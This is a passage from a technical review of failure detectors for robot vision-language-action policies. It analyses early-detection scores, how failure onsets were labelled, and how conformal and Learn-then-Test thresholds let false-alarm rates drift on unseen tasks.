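| Post-onset | normal | failure | failure |
| Trajectory (SAFE) | failure | failure | failure |

Podolinsky and colleagues train the detector on the steps before the drop because a useful warning has to come from those steps, while later ones show what a rollout looks like after it has failed. They ignore the later steps instead of labelling them normal, since a dropped lid labelled as normal would give the detector contradictory examples.

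This is almost the opposite of the advice from Park and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues. VLA-TuG keeps the early failure labels that they objected to in SAFE, and discards the steps that FailureSpot treats as failure. The disagreement is partly about what the detector is for. A detector meant to locate the drop should not raise an alarm until it happens, but one meant to prevent the drop has to respond to something earlier. There may be no earlier sign to find, in which case a detector trained on early failure labels can learn only which tasks or starting layouts tend to fail.

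### A score for early alarms

Podolinsky and colleagues plot the early detection rate against the false-alarm rate and measure the area under the curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, because they consider a detector with more false alarms than that impractical. If *E*(*x*) is the early detection rate at false-alarm rate *x*, the score is

(1 / 0.4) × ∫ *E*(*x*) d*x*, for *x* from 0 to 0.4.

Dividing by 0.4 makes the score the average early detection rate over that range. A detector that caught every failure in time without false alarms would score 100%.

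Random guessing scores 20% on this measure, not 50%. A detector that draws one random score at the start of each rollout raises alarms on the same share of failures as of successes. Every alarm comes on the first step, before any failure, so *E*(*x*) = *x*. The area under that line from 0 to 0.4 is 0.4²/2 = 0.08, and dividing by the width of the range gives 0.08/0.4 = 0.20.

A detector can score below 20% on early detection and still distinguish failures from successes. If its output stayed at zero in every success and jumped to 1 just after each failure began, its ROC-AUC would be 100% and its early-detection score would be 0%.

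### Early detection on unseen tasks

The table gives the early-detection scores in per cent, with seen tasks first. LIBERO-X is a larger benchmark related to LIBERO, and its three rows give results for holding out single tasks, whole combinations of features, and a whole skill such as pushing buttons. For LIBERO-10, Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half the rollouts, because both policies rarely failed otherwise. The real robot was a Kinova Gen3 arm running GR00T on eight tasks, with one held out at a time.

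| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Mahalanobis | FailureSpot | ActProbe | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 / 47.9 | 75.5 / 34.9 | 74.1 / 39.9 | 85.7 / 40.2 | 61.9 / 36.2 | 39.3 / 26.7 | 33.8 / 36.4 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 / 47.4 | 74.1 / 51.2 | 62.9 / 39.2 | 70.7 / 29.2 | 36.9 / 44.7 | 32.4 / 30.1 | 24.2 / 17.5 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 / 40.2 | 64.6 / 40.4 | 59.3 / 42.3 | 69.6 / 30.6 | 26.3 / 20.4 | 12.6 / 22.7 | 21.0 / 28.0 |
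| LIBERO-X, new signature | 67.0 / 47.0 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 53.7 / 46.2 | 64.4 / 22.3 | 28.0 / 26.2 | 11.9 / 13.9 | 25.6 / 28.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 / 39.0 | 62.5 / 30.1 | 56.8 / 23.5 | 71.2 / 15.9 | 30.4 / 19.6 | 20.3 / 13.6 | 24.6 / 21.5 |
| Real robot | 47.6 / 25.8 | 44.5 / 25.1 | 40.1 / 20.2 | 43.0 / 19.6 | not run | not run | not run |

On new skills, VLA-TuG's score dropped 60%, from 47.8 points above random to 19.0, and SAFE-LSTM's fell to only 10.1 points above random. Mahalanobis distance had the best score on seen tasks in this test, 71.2%, but its score fell to 15.9% on new skills, below that of random alarms. Stored vectors evidently work very well for timing alarms when the tasks are familiar.

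The real-robot scores on unseen tasks are so close to the random score of 20% that they offer little evidence of early warning. VLA-TuG was 5.8 points above random, SAFE-LSTM was 5.1 points above and Mahalanobis distance was 0.4 below. The standard deviations across the 40 runs were 11.6 points for VLA-TuG and 18.8 for SAFE-LSTM, so the 0.7-point gap between them does not show that either is better. The scores are also rough because the calibration sets were too small for the curves to start below a false-alarm rate of about 8%.

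Even on seen tasks, no detector reached 50% on the real robot. One reason may be that 57% of the robot's failures were bad grasps, which began on average only 4.7 seconds into the rollout. A gripper about to miss a mushroom may look much like one about to pick it up.

### How large is VLA-TuG's lead?

VLA-TuG had the highest score on unseen tasks in four of the six tests. The improvement of "up to 30% over the strongest learned baseline" reported in the abstract is a relative gain, from 30.1% to 39.0% on new skills, or 8.9 percentage points. This result is still the best evidence for VLA-TuG because each of the eight runs withheld a different skill, but scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 7.0 points for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for SAFE-LSTM.

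The "strongest learned baseline" is SAFE-LSTM in every comparison, even where SAFE-MLP did better. On new signatures, Podolinsky and colleagues report a gain of 14% over SAFE-LSTM, but SAFE-MLP scored 46.2% there and VLA-TuG 47.0%. On new tasks, both versions of SAFE scored higher than VLA-TuG. If the baseline is the better version of SAFE in each test, VLA-TuG's average lead over the six tests is about 2 points. That comparison is a little unfair to VLA-TuG, since a user couldn't know in advance which version would do better.

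VLA-TuG also used a constant threshold, while SAFE used the functional band from Gu and colleagues' own tests. The band can make early detection worse. When Podolinsky and colleagues applied both kinds of threshold to VLA-TuG's scores on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, one constant threshold caught 50.7% of failures in time, with false alarms on 25.8% of successes, while one band caught 47.0%, with false alarms on 30.7%. Some of VLA-TuG's lead over SAFE could therefore come from the threshold.

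Podolinsky and colleagues re-implemented all the rival detectors, and gave those that use internal vectors the same ones as VLA-TuG. They based SAFE on its released code and tried 12 configurations of each version, which seems fair. They trained ActProbe with the recipe from its public repository. FailureSpot has no public code, so they rebuilt it from the description in its paper.

FailureSpot's results are the hardest to trust. It clearly beat SAFE with π0 in Ma and colleagues' own test, but here it scored far below both versions of SAFE on seen LIBERO-X tasks. Its alarms may come late because it is trained not to raise one before the failure. The two tests also used different policies and internal vectors, and the rebuilt version may not match the original. ActProbe's 12.6% on seen tasks is also puzzling, because it did well on the first quarter of each rollout in Huang and colleagues'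 tests.

### What the labels contribute

To test the effect of the labels alone, Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG with each of the four labellings. These are its early-detection scores on LIBERO-X, with seen tasks listed first.

| Labelling | New task | New signature | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 67.9 / 40.2 | 67.0 / 47.0 | 67.8 / 39.0 |
| Onset | 48.8 / 39.9 | 47.6 / 36.6 | 46.4 / 25.5 |
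| Post-onset | 24.1 / 31.3 | 28.3 / 25.0 | 30.6 / 17.0 |
| Trajectory | 49.7 / 38.4 | 48.0 / 31.3 | 52.1 / 21.6 |

Pre-onset labels gave the best score in every column. They beat SAFE's trajectory labels by 17.4 points on new skills and by 15.7 points on the seen tasks of the same test, so the drop from seen to unseen tasks hardly changed. Podolinsky and colleagues had expected pre-onset labels to help the detector learn more generally what leads to failure. The results fit a simpler explanation, that these labels produce earlier alarms on both seen and unseen tasks.

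Post-onset labels score poorly partly because the measure counts only alarms raised before the onset. These labels train the detector to treat everything until 2.4 seconds before the onset as normal, which leaves only those 2.4 seconds for an alarm that counts.

On LIBERO-10, the choice of labels mattered much less. With π0.5, trajectory labels scored 52.0% on unseen tasks, post-onset labels 50.2%, and pre-onset labels 47.9%. With GR00T, pre-onset labels scored highest, by 3.6 to 7.9 points. All these differences are within the variation between runs.

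These results also don't justify expecting a 17-point gain from relabelling SAFE's data. With SAFE's labels and the same internal vectors, VLA-TuG scored 21.6% on new skills and SAFE-LSTM scored 30.1%, so something else in SAFE-LSTM's training or threshold must have helped it. Podolinsky and colleagues did not train SAFE-LSTM with pre-onset labels, which would most directly test whether the gain comes from the labels or the rest of the design.

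### Who decided when the failures began

Gemini, Google's vision-language model, labelled the failure onsets in these tests. It estimated a rough failure time from the full video of a failed rollout, then picked a single frame from a slowed-down clip around that time. Podolinsky and colleagues gave it much the same rules that Gu and colleagues gave their annotators, including placing the onset at the end of the rollout if the robot was merely too slow. The labelling cost about one cent per failed rollout, but Podolinsky and colleagues don't report checking Gemini's labels against human ones.

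VLA-TuG is both trained on those marks and scored against them, so an error in them affects it twice. SAFE doesn't train on them. If Gemini tends to mark a certain kind of failure late, VLA-TuG will have learned from some steps after the real onset, and its late alarms on such failures will count as early.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested how much the exact onset times matter by moving every onset later and rescoring the same alarms. With a 2-second shift, VLA-TuG gained 2.1 to 2.4 points on unseen LIBERO-X tasks and SAFE-LSTM gained 3.5 to 4.0, so VLA-TuG's lead on new skills shrank only from 8.9 to 7.8 points. On the real robot, a 1-second shift put SAFE-LSTM ahead, 26.8% to 26.3%. They did not move the onsets earlier, which would show how many of the "early" alarms came only just before the onset.

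STAC gained the most from the shift. Moving the failure onsets 2 seconds later raised its score with π0.5 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks from 36.4% to 53.2%, close to VLA-TuG's 55.4%. Many of its alarms must have come within 2 seconds after the failure began. That is too late to prevent a dropped lid but may be soon enough to stop the arm before it does more damage.

### Is there enough time to act?

Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early even if it comes on the same step as the onset, which leaves no time to prevent anything. On LIBERO-X the policy plans every 0.4 seconds, so an alarm one step ahead gives a person almost no time to respond, though an automatic stop might still work. Podolinsky and colleagues don't report how many seconds of warning VLA-TuG gives.

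In a few example rollouts, the alarm left enough time to correct the robot. In one simulation, it paused the robot just before it put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. A simple rule then moved the gripper towards the correct side, and the policy finished the task. These demonstrations are hand-picked, and there are no reported success rates for the method as a whole.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a warning time in seconds for a real robot running π0.5 on a task with a stove. Its detector caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, with one false alarm in 8 successes. But the detector had trained on other attempts at the same task, and an operator may well stop the robot only after a failure has begun, so the alarms may not have come before the failures.

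## How far do false-alarm rates drift from their targets on unseen tasks?

With ordinary conformal thresholds, VLA-TuG's false-alarm rate on unseen simulated tasks was roughly 1.5 to 2 times its target. At a 20% target, the rate was 37.2% with a constant threshold and 30.7% with a functional band, compared with 19.2% and 18.0% on seen tasks. The drift varies widely between detectors. On another set of simulated tasks, again with targets averaging 20%, rough estimates of the false-alarm rate range from 7% for Hide-and-Seek to 50% for one version of SAFE.

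### SAFE missed its target in three settings out of five

In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues calibrated functional bands on successes from seen tasks, then measured the share of successes on unseen tasks that raised no alarm. If the guarantee carried over, a 20% false-alarm target would leave at least 80% of successes without an alarm. The share stayed close to its target with OpenVLA on LIBERO and with the π0 reproduction on SimplerEnv. SAFE raised more false alarms than the target allowed with π0 on LIBERO and with π0-FAST on both LIBERO and the real Franka arm. None of the comparison methods kept to the target in all five settings either.

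The size of these misses is hard to judge because the paper shows them only in plots, without a table, and from one random seed. The plots therefore cover only one choice of held-out tasks, with three tasks on LIBERO and one per robot on SimplerEnv. The choice of calibration rollouts also adds noise. Judging by the policies' success rates, the LIBERO calibration sets held roughly 75 to 120 successes. If half of those went into the ranking step, the long-run false-alarm rate at a 20% target would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points, even with no change of task. There is also no check of whether the bands met their targets on seen tasks, because calibration used all the seen-task rollouts left over from training.

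For π0 on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC was almost the same on seen and unseen tasks (73.5% and 73.3%), but SAFE's false-alarm rate was above its target. Similar ROC-AUC on seen and unseen tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that the false-alarm rate will stay on target, because scores on new tasks can rise without changing their order.

In the π0-FAST experiments on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures at the first timestep, with a false-alarm target of 15%. The robot has hardly moved by then, so an alarm can reflect little except the task and the starting scene. Gu and colleagues present these alarms as forecasting failures well in advance, but the false-alarm rate in this setting was also above its target, so some of them may mean only that the detector gave high scores to whole tasks it wasn't trained on.

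Gu and colleagues defend the bands as a principled way to choose a threshold. They add that SAFE misses fewer failures than the other methods, which they reasonably consider more important than false alarms where safety is at stake. However, if a detector's scores are generally higher on new tasks, more of them will cross the threshold, so it will catch more failures and also raise more false alarms. A higher detection rate is therefore evidence of a better detector only when the methods are compared at the same realized false-alarm rate, rather than the same target rate.

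### VLA-TuG's rates at seven targets

Podolinsky and colleagues report the numbers that SAFE's plots lack, for 14 runs on LIBERO-X. Three runs held out single tasks, three held out combinations of features, and eight each held out a different skill. Each run used 66 to 90 successful rollouts for calibration and a second set of similar size, also from seen tasks, to check the threshold. No run used its unseen tasks for training or calibration.

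This experiment compares ways of setting a threshold on VLA-TuG's own scores. The "baselines" in the abstract are the max-conformal rule and the functional band, and they almost certainly don't include rival detectors such as SAFE. The paper doesn't quite state this, but its results table has one row per calibration method and names no other detector. The figures therefore describe how conformal thresholds perform on VLA-TuG's scores, and false-alarm rates could drift more or less with scores from SAFE or FailureSpot.

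The table shows average false-alarm rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs. The ratio columns show the unseen-task rate divided by the target.

| Target | Constant, seen | Constant, unseen | Ratio | Band, seen | Band, unseen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 ± 4.4 | 15.6 ± 12.3 | 1.56 | 9.8 ± 5.8 | 14.9 ± 9.4 | 1.49 |
| 15 | 14.2 ± 7.3 | 25.8 ± 12.3 | 1.72 | 13.2 ± 6.1 | 21.9 ± 11.9 | 1.46 |
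| 20 | 19.2 ± 7.2 | 37.2 ± 13.8 | 1.86 | 18.0 ± 6.1 | 30.7 ± 11.1 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 25.1 ± 8.1 | 48.7 ± 14.3 | 1.95 | 22.7 ± 7.0 | 42.5 ± 12.1 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 28.6 ± 7.9 | 56.9 ± 13.4 | 1.90 | 27.8 ± 7.4 | 54.1 ± 15.3 | 1.80 |
| 40 | 37.6 ± 6.2 | 69.8 ± 14.1 | 1.75 | 38.7 ± 7.3 | 74.0 ± 15.0 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 46.1 ± 6.2 | 79.2 ± 13.2 | 1.58 | 49.0 ± 7.2 | 83.1 ± 12.6 | 1.66 |

On seen tasks, both methods' average false-alarm rates were at or just below the target in every row, as the theory predicts, except for an excess of 0.1 points in one. On unseen tasks, both methods exceeded every target. The ratio of the actual rate to the target falls again at the highest targets only because a rate can't exceed 100%, which caps the ratio at 2 for a 50% target. In percentage points, the constant threshold's excess grows from 5.6 at a 10% target to nearly 30 at a 40% target.

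For targets up to 30%, the band's false-alarm rate drifted less than the constant threshold's, but the band also raised fewer timely alarms. With a 20% target on unseen tasks, it caught 47.0% of failures at or before onset, compared with 61.8% for the constant threshold. The band's lower false-alarm rate is therefore not evidence that it works better on new tasks.

With a constant threshold and a 20% target, the early detection rate fell from 72.9% on seen tasks to 61.8% on unseen ones, while the false-alarm rate nearly doubled. The scores didn't simply rise across the board, since that would have increased early detections too. On seen tasks, the detector flagged a failure in time almost four times as often as it flagged a success, but on unseen tasks it did so less than twice as often. Recalibrating on the new task could bring the false-alarm rate back to 20%, but it wouldn't make the detector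 any better at telling failures from successes.

At this target, 73.6% of alarms on the unseen tasks were still genuine, largely because the policy failed in 58% of all its LIBERO-X rollouts. With a more reliable policy, false alarms would make up a much larger share of alarms. If a policy failed in 100 of 1,000 attempts at new tasks and the detector had the same rates, the detector would raise about 62 timely alarms and interrupt 335 attempts that would have succeeded. With a false-alarm rate at the 20% target, it would interrupt 180.

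### Why half the runs miss the target even on familiar tasks

An average false-alarm rate can meet its target even when many individual runs exceed it, which matters because a user has only one calibration set. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also report how many of the 14 runs had a measured rate at or below the target.

| Target | Constant, seen | Constant, unseen | Band, seen | Band, unseen |
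|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 15% | 8 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 25% | 8 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 30% | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 40% | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

On seen tasks, the constant threshold met its target in 57–71% of runs. The low end of that range is almost exactly what a correctly working conformal threshold should achieve. Podolinsky and colleagues treat these results as a weakness and say the threshold "can give a false sense of safety". It may well mislead users, even if it is working correctly.

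With 80 calibration successes and a 20% target, the threshold is the 65th smallest calibration score, which is the 16th highest. On 80 new successes from the same tasks, the measured false-alarm rate is at or below 20% if no more than 16 score above the threshold.

The target is met if at most 16 test successes score above the 16th highest calibration score. The calibration and test sets come from the same source and are the same size, so half the time the 16th highest calibration score is above the 16th highest test score, and at most 15 test successes exceed it. Exactly 16 exceed it in another 7.8% of cases, so the target should be met 57.8% of the time. It was met in 8 of 14 runs, or 57%.

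Some of the missed targets come from the finite test set rather than the threshold. With infinitely many test successes, the false-alarm rate would still vary between calibration sets around 19.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and about 54% of calibration sets would meet a 20% target. Measuring the rate on only 80 successes raises the expected standard deviation to 6.2 points. The observed standard deviation on seen tasks was 7.2 points, so random variation in the calibration and test sets could account for most of it.

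None of this can explain the false-alarm rates on unseen tasks. Even averaged across runs, the rate is 37.2%, about four of those 4.4-point standard deviations above 19.8%. If 14 independent runs each had a 54% chance of meeting the target, three or fewer would meet it only about 1% of the time. The runs aren't independent, so that figure is only a guide, but no run with a constant threshold met its target when the target was 30% or higher.

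The share of runs that meet a target doesn't measure how far the others missed it, so a run with a false-alarm rate of 21% counts the same as one with 60%. Half the runs met the 10% target on unseen tasks, nearly as many as on seen tasks. But the average rate on unseen tasks was 15.6%, so the other seven runs must have averaged at least 21%. At the 20% target, the 11 runs that missed must have averaged at least 42%.

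The abstract reports that the false-alarm bound held on unseen tasks in "at most 21%" of runs for the baselines, which understates their performance. The figure leaves out the 10% target, where the bound held in 50% of runs with the constant threshold and 36% with the band. It also conflicts with the band's 29% at the 15% target. The 10% target was omitted because Learn-then-Test returned no threshold for it, which left nothing to compare.

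### How much the drift depends on the task

With a constant threshold and a 20% target, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate across runs roughly doubled, from 7.2 points on seen tasks to 13.8 on unseen ones. Much of the increase is probably due to different runs holding out different tasks. If the rates on unseen tasks were roughly normally distributed, about a third of runs would have rates below 23% or above 51%. A user who knew the average drift would still have little idea what false-alarm rate to expect on a particular new task.

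The 14 runs also cover only ten distinct sets of unseen rollouts. The three runs that held out single tasks all used the same set, the three that held out combinations of features shared another, and the eight skill runs each had different unseen tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues say that the figures show trends rather than precise rates.

They also write that the guarantees weaken gradually as tasks become less familiar. That is plausible, but the published rates pool all three kinds of held-out task, so we can't tell whether a new skill causes more false alarms than a new combination of familiar features. Splitting the results by kind of task would be an easy way to find out.

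Rates for single tasks are even harder to estimate. Of the 2,180 rollouts from LIBERO-X, 922 succeeded, or about four for each of the 218 tasks. With four successes, a task's measured false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. An average of 37% might mean that every new task has a rate near 37%, or that the detector flags nearly every success on some tasks and almost none on the rest. The difference matters because users can tolerate a moderately annoying monitor, but will switch it off on a task where nearly every success trips the alarm.

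### Could a stricter target compensate?

If the real false-alarm rate is nearly double the target, a user could set a lower target. A constant threshold set for about 12%, or a band set for about 14%, would have given a rate of 20% on the unseen LIBERO-X tasks, based on interpolation between the rows of the first table.

Lowering the target from 20% to 10% cut the constant threshold's early detection rate on unseen tasks from 61.8% to 35.3%. This correction is also specific to VLA-TuG, GR00T and LIBERO-X. Finding the right factor for another detector or set of tasks would require measuring the detector's false-alarm rate on tasks held out from calibration. Even then, the rate varies enough between runs that many users would end up well above or below 20%.

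In three papers that tested bands on held-out tasks, the successful runs used for calibration came from tasks the detector had trained on, which probably made the thresholds too low for other tasks. Splitting the tasks into three groups, for training, calibration and testing, might work better, because the calibration tasks would then be as new to the detector as the test tasks. LIBERO-X has 218 tasks, which is enough for this split.

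The guarantee still wouldn't hold exactly, because successes on one task resemble one another and a few calibration tasks can't represent every new one. If the new task involved a skill missing from the calibration tasks, the false-alarm rate could still drift. But the experiment would separate the effect of the task's novelty from the effect of training the detector on the calibration tasks, which the current results mix together. It would leave less data for training, which is a drawback with only ten tasks, as in LIBERO-10.

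### Estimating the rates behind Hide-and-Seek's accuracy

Park and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that exchangeability "holds approximately" when a band calibrated on seen tasks is used on unseen ones, because Hide-and-Seek's scores on successful rollouts look stable across both. They also cite its strong accuracy on unseen tasks. But their main results are all accuracies, and balanced accuracy can stay high even when the false-alarm rate drifts. Still, we can calculate the false-alarm rates from the accuracies they report.

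On two sets of unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek's average false-alarm rate was below its average target of 20%. This is the best evidence so far that a band calibrated on seen tasks can stay within its target on unseen real ones. The limits on the rate come from balanced accuracy, because the false-alarm rate and the share of missed failures add up to twice the gap between balanced accuracy and 100%. Balanced accuracy was 97.2% on unseen KITCHEN tasks with the real xArm, so the false-alarm rate was at most 5.6%. On unseen CUBE tasks it was 91.4%, so the false-alarm rate was at most 17.2%. Both scores are averages over targets of 15%, 20% and 25%.

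For lower accuracies the ceiling says little, but the π0 experiments on LIBERO-10 allow a rough estimate. Park and colleagues also report a weighted accuracy, which is just the share of all rollouts that the detector classified correctly. If *B* is the balanced accuracy, *W* the weighted accuracy and *p* the share of rollouts that succeeded, then

false-alarm rate = 1 − *B* − (*W* − *B*) / (2*p* − 1).

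On unseen tasks, SAFE-LSTM had a balanced accuracy of 60.9%, which counts successes and failures equally, and a weighted accuracy of 52.8%, which counts them in proportion to how often they occur. Its accuracy was lower when successes counted for more, so it must have flagged many successful rollouts as failures. If successes are weighted by π0's overall success rate of 84.2%, the two accuracies imply a false-alarm rate of about 51% (0.391 + 0.081/0.684).

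The success rate on the held-out tasks may have differed from 84.2%, so the table gives the range of estimates for success rates from 80% to 95%. All figures are percentages, and the average target is 20%.

| Detector | False-alarm rate, seen | False-alarm rate, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 5–7 | 6–8 |
| SAFE-MLP | 6–8 | 9–13 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 10–14 | 48–53 |
| LogpZO | 13–16 | 32 |
| RND | 16–21 | 28–34 |
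| Mahalanobis distance | 13–15 | 50–57 |

These estimates are rough because the formula is exact only for one run at one target, while the published accuracies average over three runs and three targets. SAFE-LSTM's weighted accuracy on unseen tasks also had a standard deviation of 17.6 points. Most of the seen-task estimates are well below 20%, so either the bands were conservative or the estimates are a little low. Still, a gap between 7% and 50% is probably too wide to be an artefact.

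If the estimates are roughly right, Park and colleagues' claim holds for their own detector but not for the others. All six detectors used the same policy, tasks and kind of band, yet four exceeded the target false-alarm rate on unseen tasks, and two more than doubled it. Whether the guarantee holds on a new task therefore depends on the detector's scores as well as the task. Mahalanobis distance, LogpZO and RND all at least partly measure how unfamiliar the policy's internal vectors are, so it is unsurprising that their false-alarm rates rose on unseen tasks. SAFE-LSTM's rise is harder to explain, because SAFE-MLP trains on the same labels and stayed below the target.

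The estimate for SAFE-MLP also seems to conflict with *SAFE*, whose plots show SAFE's false-alarm rate above target with π0 on LIBERO. Both results could be right, because each paper used its own rollouts and held out different random tasks, and the plots come from a single split.

A detector can meet its false-alarm target and still miss many failures. When Park and colleagues replaced Hide-and-Seek's band with a constant conformal threshold, the detector was far less accurate with π0 on unseen tasks. By the same calculation, the constant threshold's false-alarm rate was between zero and 9%, well within the target, but it caught only 40–50% of the failures, compared with about 85% for the band.

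The calculation doesn't work for Park and colleagues' other simulated tests. OpenVLA succeeded in 51% of its rollouts, so balanced and weighted accuracy are nearly equal and comparing them isn't informative. On VLABench, where π0.5 succeeded in 40.3% of rollouts, small errors in the success rate change the result too much, and several estimates for the seen tasks are below zero.

### Where the published scores can't show drift

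According to Podolinsky and colleagues' survey of earlier detectors, SAFE, ActProbe, STAC and FailureSpot have a formal guarantee on false alarms. That guarantee covers only the tasks used to calibrate the detector, not unseen tasks. The main scores for FailureSpot and ActProbe are ROC-AUCs, and VLA-FAIL's is the area under a precision-recall curve. None of these depends on a chosen threshold, so they can't show whether a detector's false-alarm rate stayed at its target. SAFECAST's F1 does depend on a threshold, but it combines false alarms with missed failures and also varies with how often the policy fails.

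The clearest evidence that false-alarm rates drift when the scene changes still comes from the towel-folding and spill-wiping experiments by Xu and colleagues, but those used single-task policies and don't establish what rate to expect from a VLA.

False-alarm rates would be most useful to measure on real robots, but they are also hardest to measure there. Podolinsky and colleagues left their Kinova arm out of this analysis because its calibration sets were so small. With 13 calibration successes, a 20% target puts the threshold at the second highest calibration score. Across calibration sets, the long-run false-alarm rate on seen tasks would then average 14.3%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The held-out task in each run had about 18 successes on average, so a single false alarm would move the measured rate by more than 5 percentage points.

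## Does limiting missed failures as well make the false-alarm target hold on new tasks?

The false-alarm target holds more often, but mainly because the alarm threshold is stricter. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG with Learn-then-Test, which returns a threshold only if it passes statistical tests for both false alarms and early detection. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of the runs where the method returned a threshold. For most targets, that was far more often than with conformal thresholds. But the false-alarm rate was 1.5 to 1.9 times as high on unseen tasks as on seen ones, about the same increase as with conformal thresholds.

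### Two targets for one threshold

Limits on missed failures are older than VLAs. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used as few as 1/ε data points to tune warning systems for drivers and for robot grasping so that fewer than a chosen share ε of unsafe situations went without an alert. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a similar limit and warns that tightening it can cause more false alarms. A limit on misses alone is no more useful than a limit on false alarms alone, because a detector that always raises an alarm misses nothing.

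Podolinsky and colleagues therefore set two targets, a false-alarm rate of at most α and an early detection rate of at least β. Their method comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) and runs a hypothesis test on each candidate threshold. The hypothesis is that the threshold violates at least one target, and the method accepts the threshold only if the calibration data make that hypothesis implausible.

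VLA-TuG's calibration works as follows:

1. List 181 candidate thresholds, from almost 0 to almost 1.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration successes that raise an alarm and the calibration failures that raise none by the time the failure begins.
3. For each count, compute a p-value, the chance of a count that low or lower if the true rate were exactly at the limit. Keep the larger of the two p-values, because the threshold has to meet both targets.
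4. From each of 40 starting points, move up the list and accept thresholds as long as the p-value is at most 0.0025. Stop at the first one that fails.
5. Use the accepted threshold with the highest early detection rate on the calibration set. If there is none, return no threshold.

The limit of 0.0025 is a 10% error allowance divided by 40. A sequence of tests that stops at the first threshold that fails can accept a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one it reaches, so one allowance covers the whole sequence. The search needs several starting points because low thresholds cause too many false alarms, high ones miss too many failures, and the location of the acceptable ones isn't known in advance.

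With at least 90% probability, every accepted threshold meets both targets on rollouts exchangeable with the calibration set. This guarantee is stronger than the conformal one, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

### One test in numbers

Suppose the false-alarm target is 20% and, at some threshold, 6 of 80 calibration successes raise an alarm. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, we would expect 16 alarms. The chance of 6 or fewer is

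*p* = Σ C(80, *i*) × 0.2^*i* × 0.8^(80 − *i*), for *i* from 0 to 6,

which is about 0.0018. That is below 0.0025, so the threshold passes this test. With 7 alarms, *p* is 0.0053 and the threshold fails. Learn-then-Test therefore accepts a threshold for a 20% target only if at most 7.5% of these successes raise an alarm. The max-conformal rule would allow 15 of the 80, or 18.75%.

The detection test is similarly strict. With 100 calibration failures and an early detection target of 35%, the detector has to catch at least 50 of those failures in time.

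This strictness comes partly from the 90% confidence level and partly from the search. A single threshold chosen in advance could have up to 10 false alarms in 80 and still pass at 90% confidence. Dividing the error allowance among 40 starting points lowers the limit to 6.

The search could probably be made more efficient, because neither the false-alarm rate nor the early detection rate can increase as the threshold rises. One sequence could test false alarms from the highest threshold down, and another could test early detection from the lowest threshold up, each with a 5% chance of error. Any threshold that passed in both sequences would meet both targets with the same 90% confidence. This method would allow 9 false alarms in 80 successes and require only 44 timely detections in 100 failures, so it would probably find a threshold in more runs.

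### When no threshold passes

Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 simulated runs, depending on the target. The results list no certified runs at a 10% false-alarm target. To be certified at that target, a threshold could have at most one false alarm in 80 successes. The same threshold would also need 20 timely detections in 100 failures, even for a 10% early detection target, the lowest that Podolinsky and colleagues tried.

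The number of refusals also depends on how Podolinsky and colleagues chose the detection targets. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early detection target, in steps of 5 percentage points, that at least half the runs could support. A lower detection target could have produced fewer refusals. This rule also leaves a row empty if at least half the runs could not support any one detection target, so a few runs might have been certifiable at 10%.

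A refusal never breaks the guarantee, because Angelopoulos and colleagues count an empty set of thresholds as meeting it. The 90% figure therefore allows errors in 10% of all calibration attempts, including refusals. If half the attempts end in refusal, up to 20% of the thresholds returned could miss a target without violating the guarantee. In the experiment, every certified run met both targets on seen tasks.

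Podolinsky and colleagues argue that a user learns from a refusal, before deployment, that the model can't support the requested rates. That is useful on familiar tasks and better than receiving a threshold with no warning. But the tests use only rollouts from seen tasks, so their result doesn't depend on which new task comes next, and a returned threshold doesn't indicate that the detector will work on that task.

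Small calibration sets can force a refusal no matter how good the detector is. Each real-robot run had about 13 successes. With 13 successes and no false alarms, the p-value for a 20% target is 0.8¹³, or about 0.055, far above the 0.0025 cutoff. Even with no false alarms, at least 27 successes are needed to meet the cutoff.

### Results on unseen tasks

The table gives results for the 14 LIBERO-X runs. Targets and false-alarm rates are percentages, and each false-alarm rate is an average over the runs that got a threshold.

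| False-alarm target | Early detection target | Runs with a threshold | False-alarm rate, seen | False-alarm rate, unseen | False-alarm target held, unseen | Detection target held, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 0 of 14 | – | – | – | – |
| 15 | 15 | 7 of 14 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 35 | 7 of 14 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25 | 35 | 8 of 14 | 12.4 | 22.7 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
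| 30 | 45 | 7 of 14 | 15.2 | 24.5 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40 | 55 | 10 of 14 | 24.1 | 43.3 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50 | 65 | 10 of 14 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

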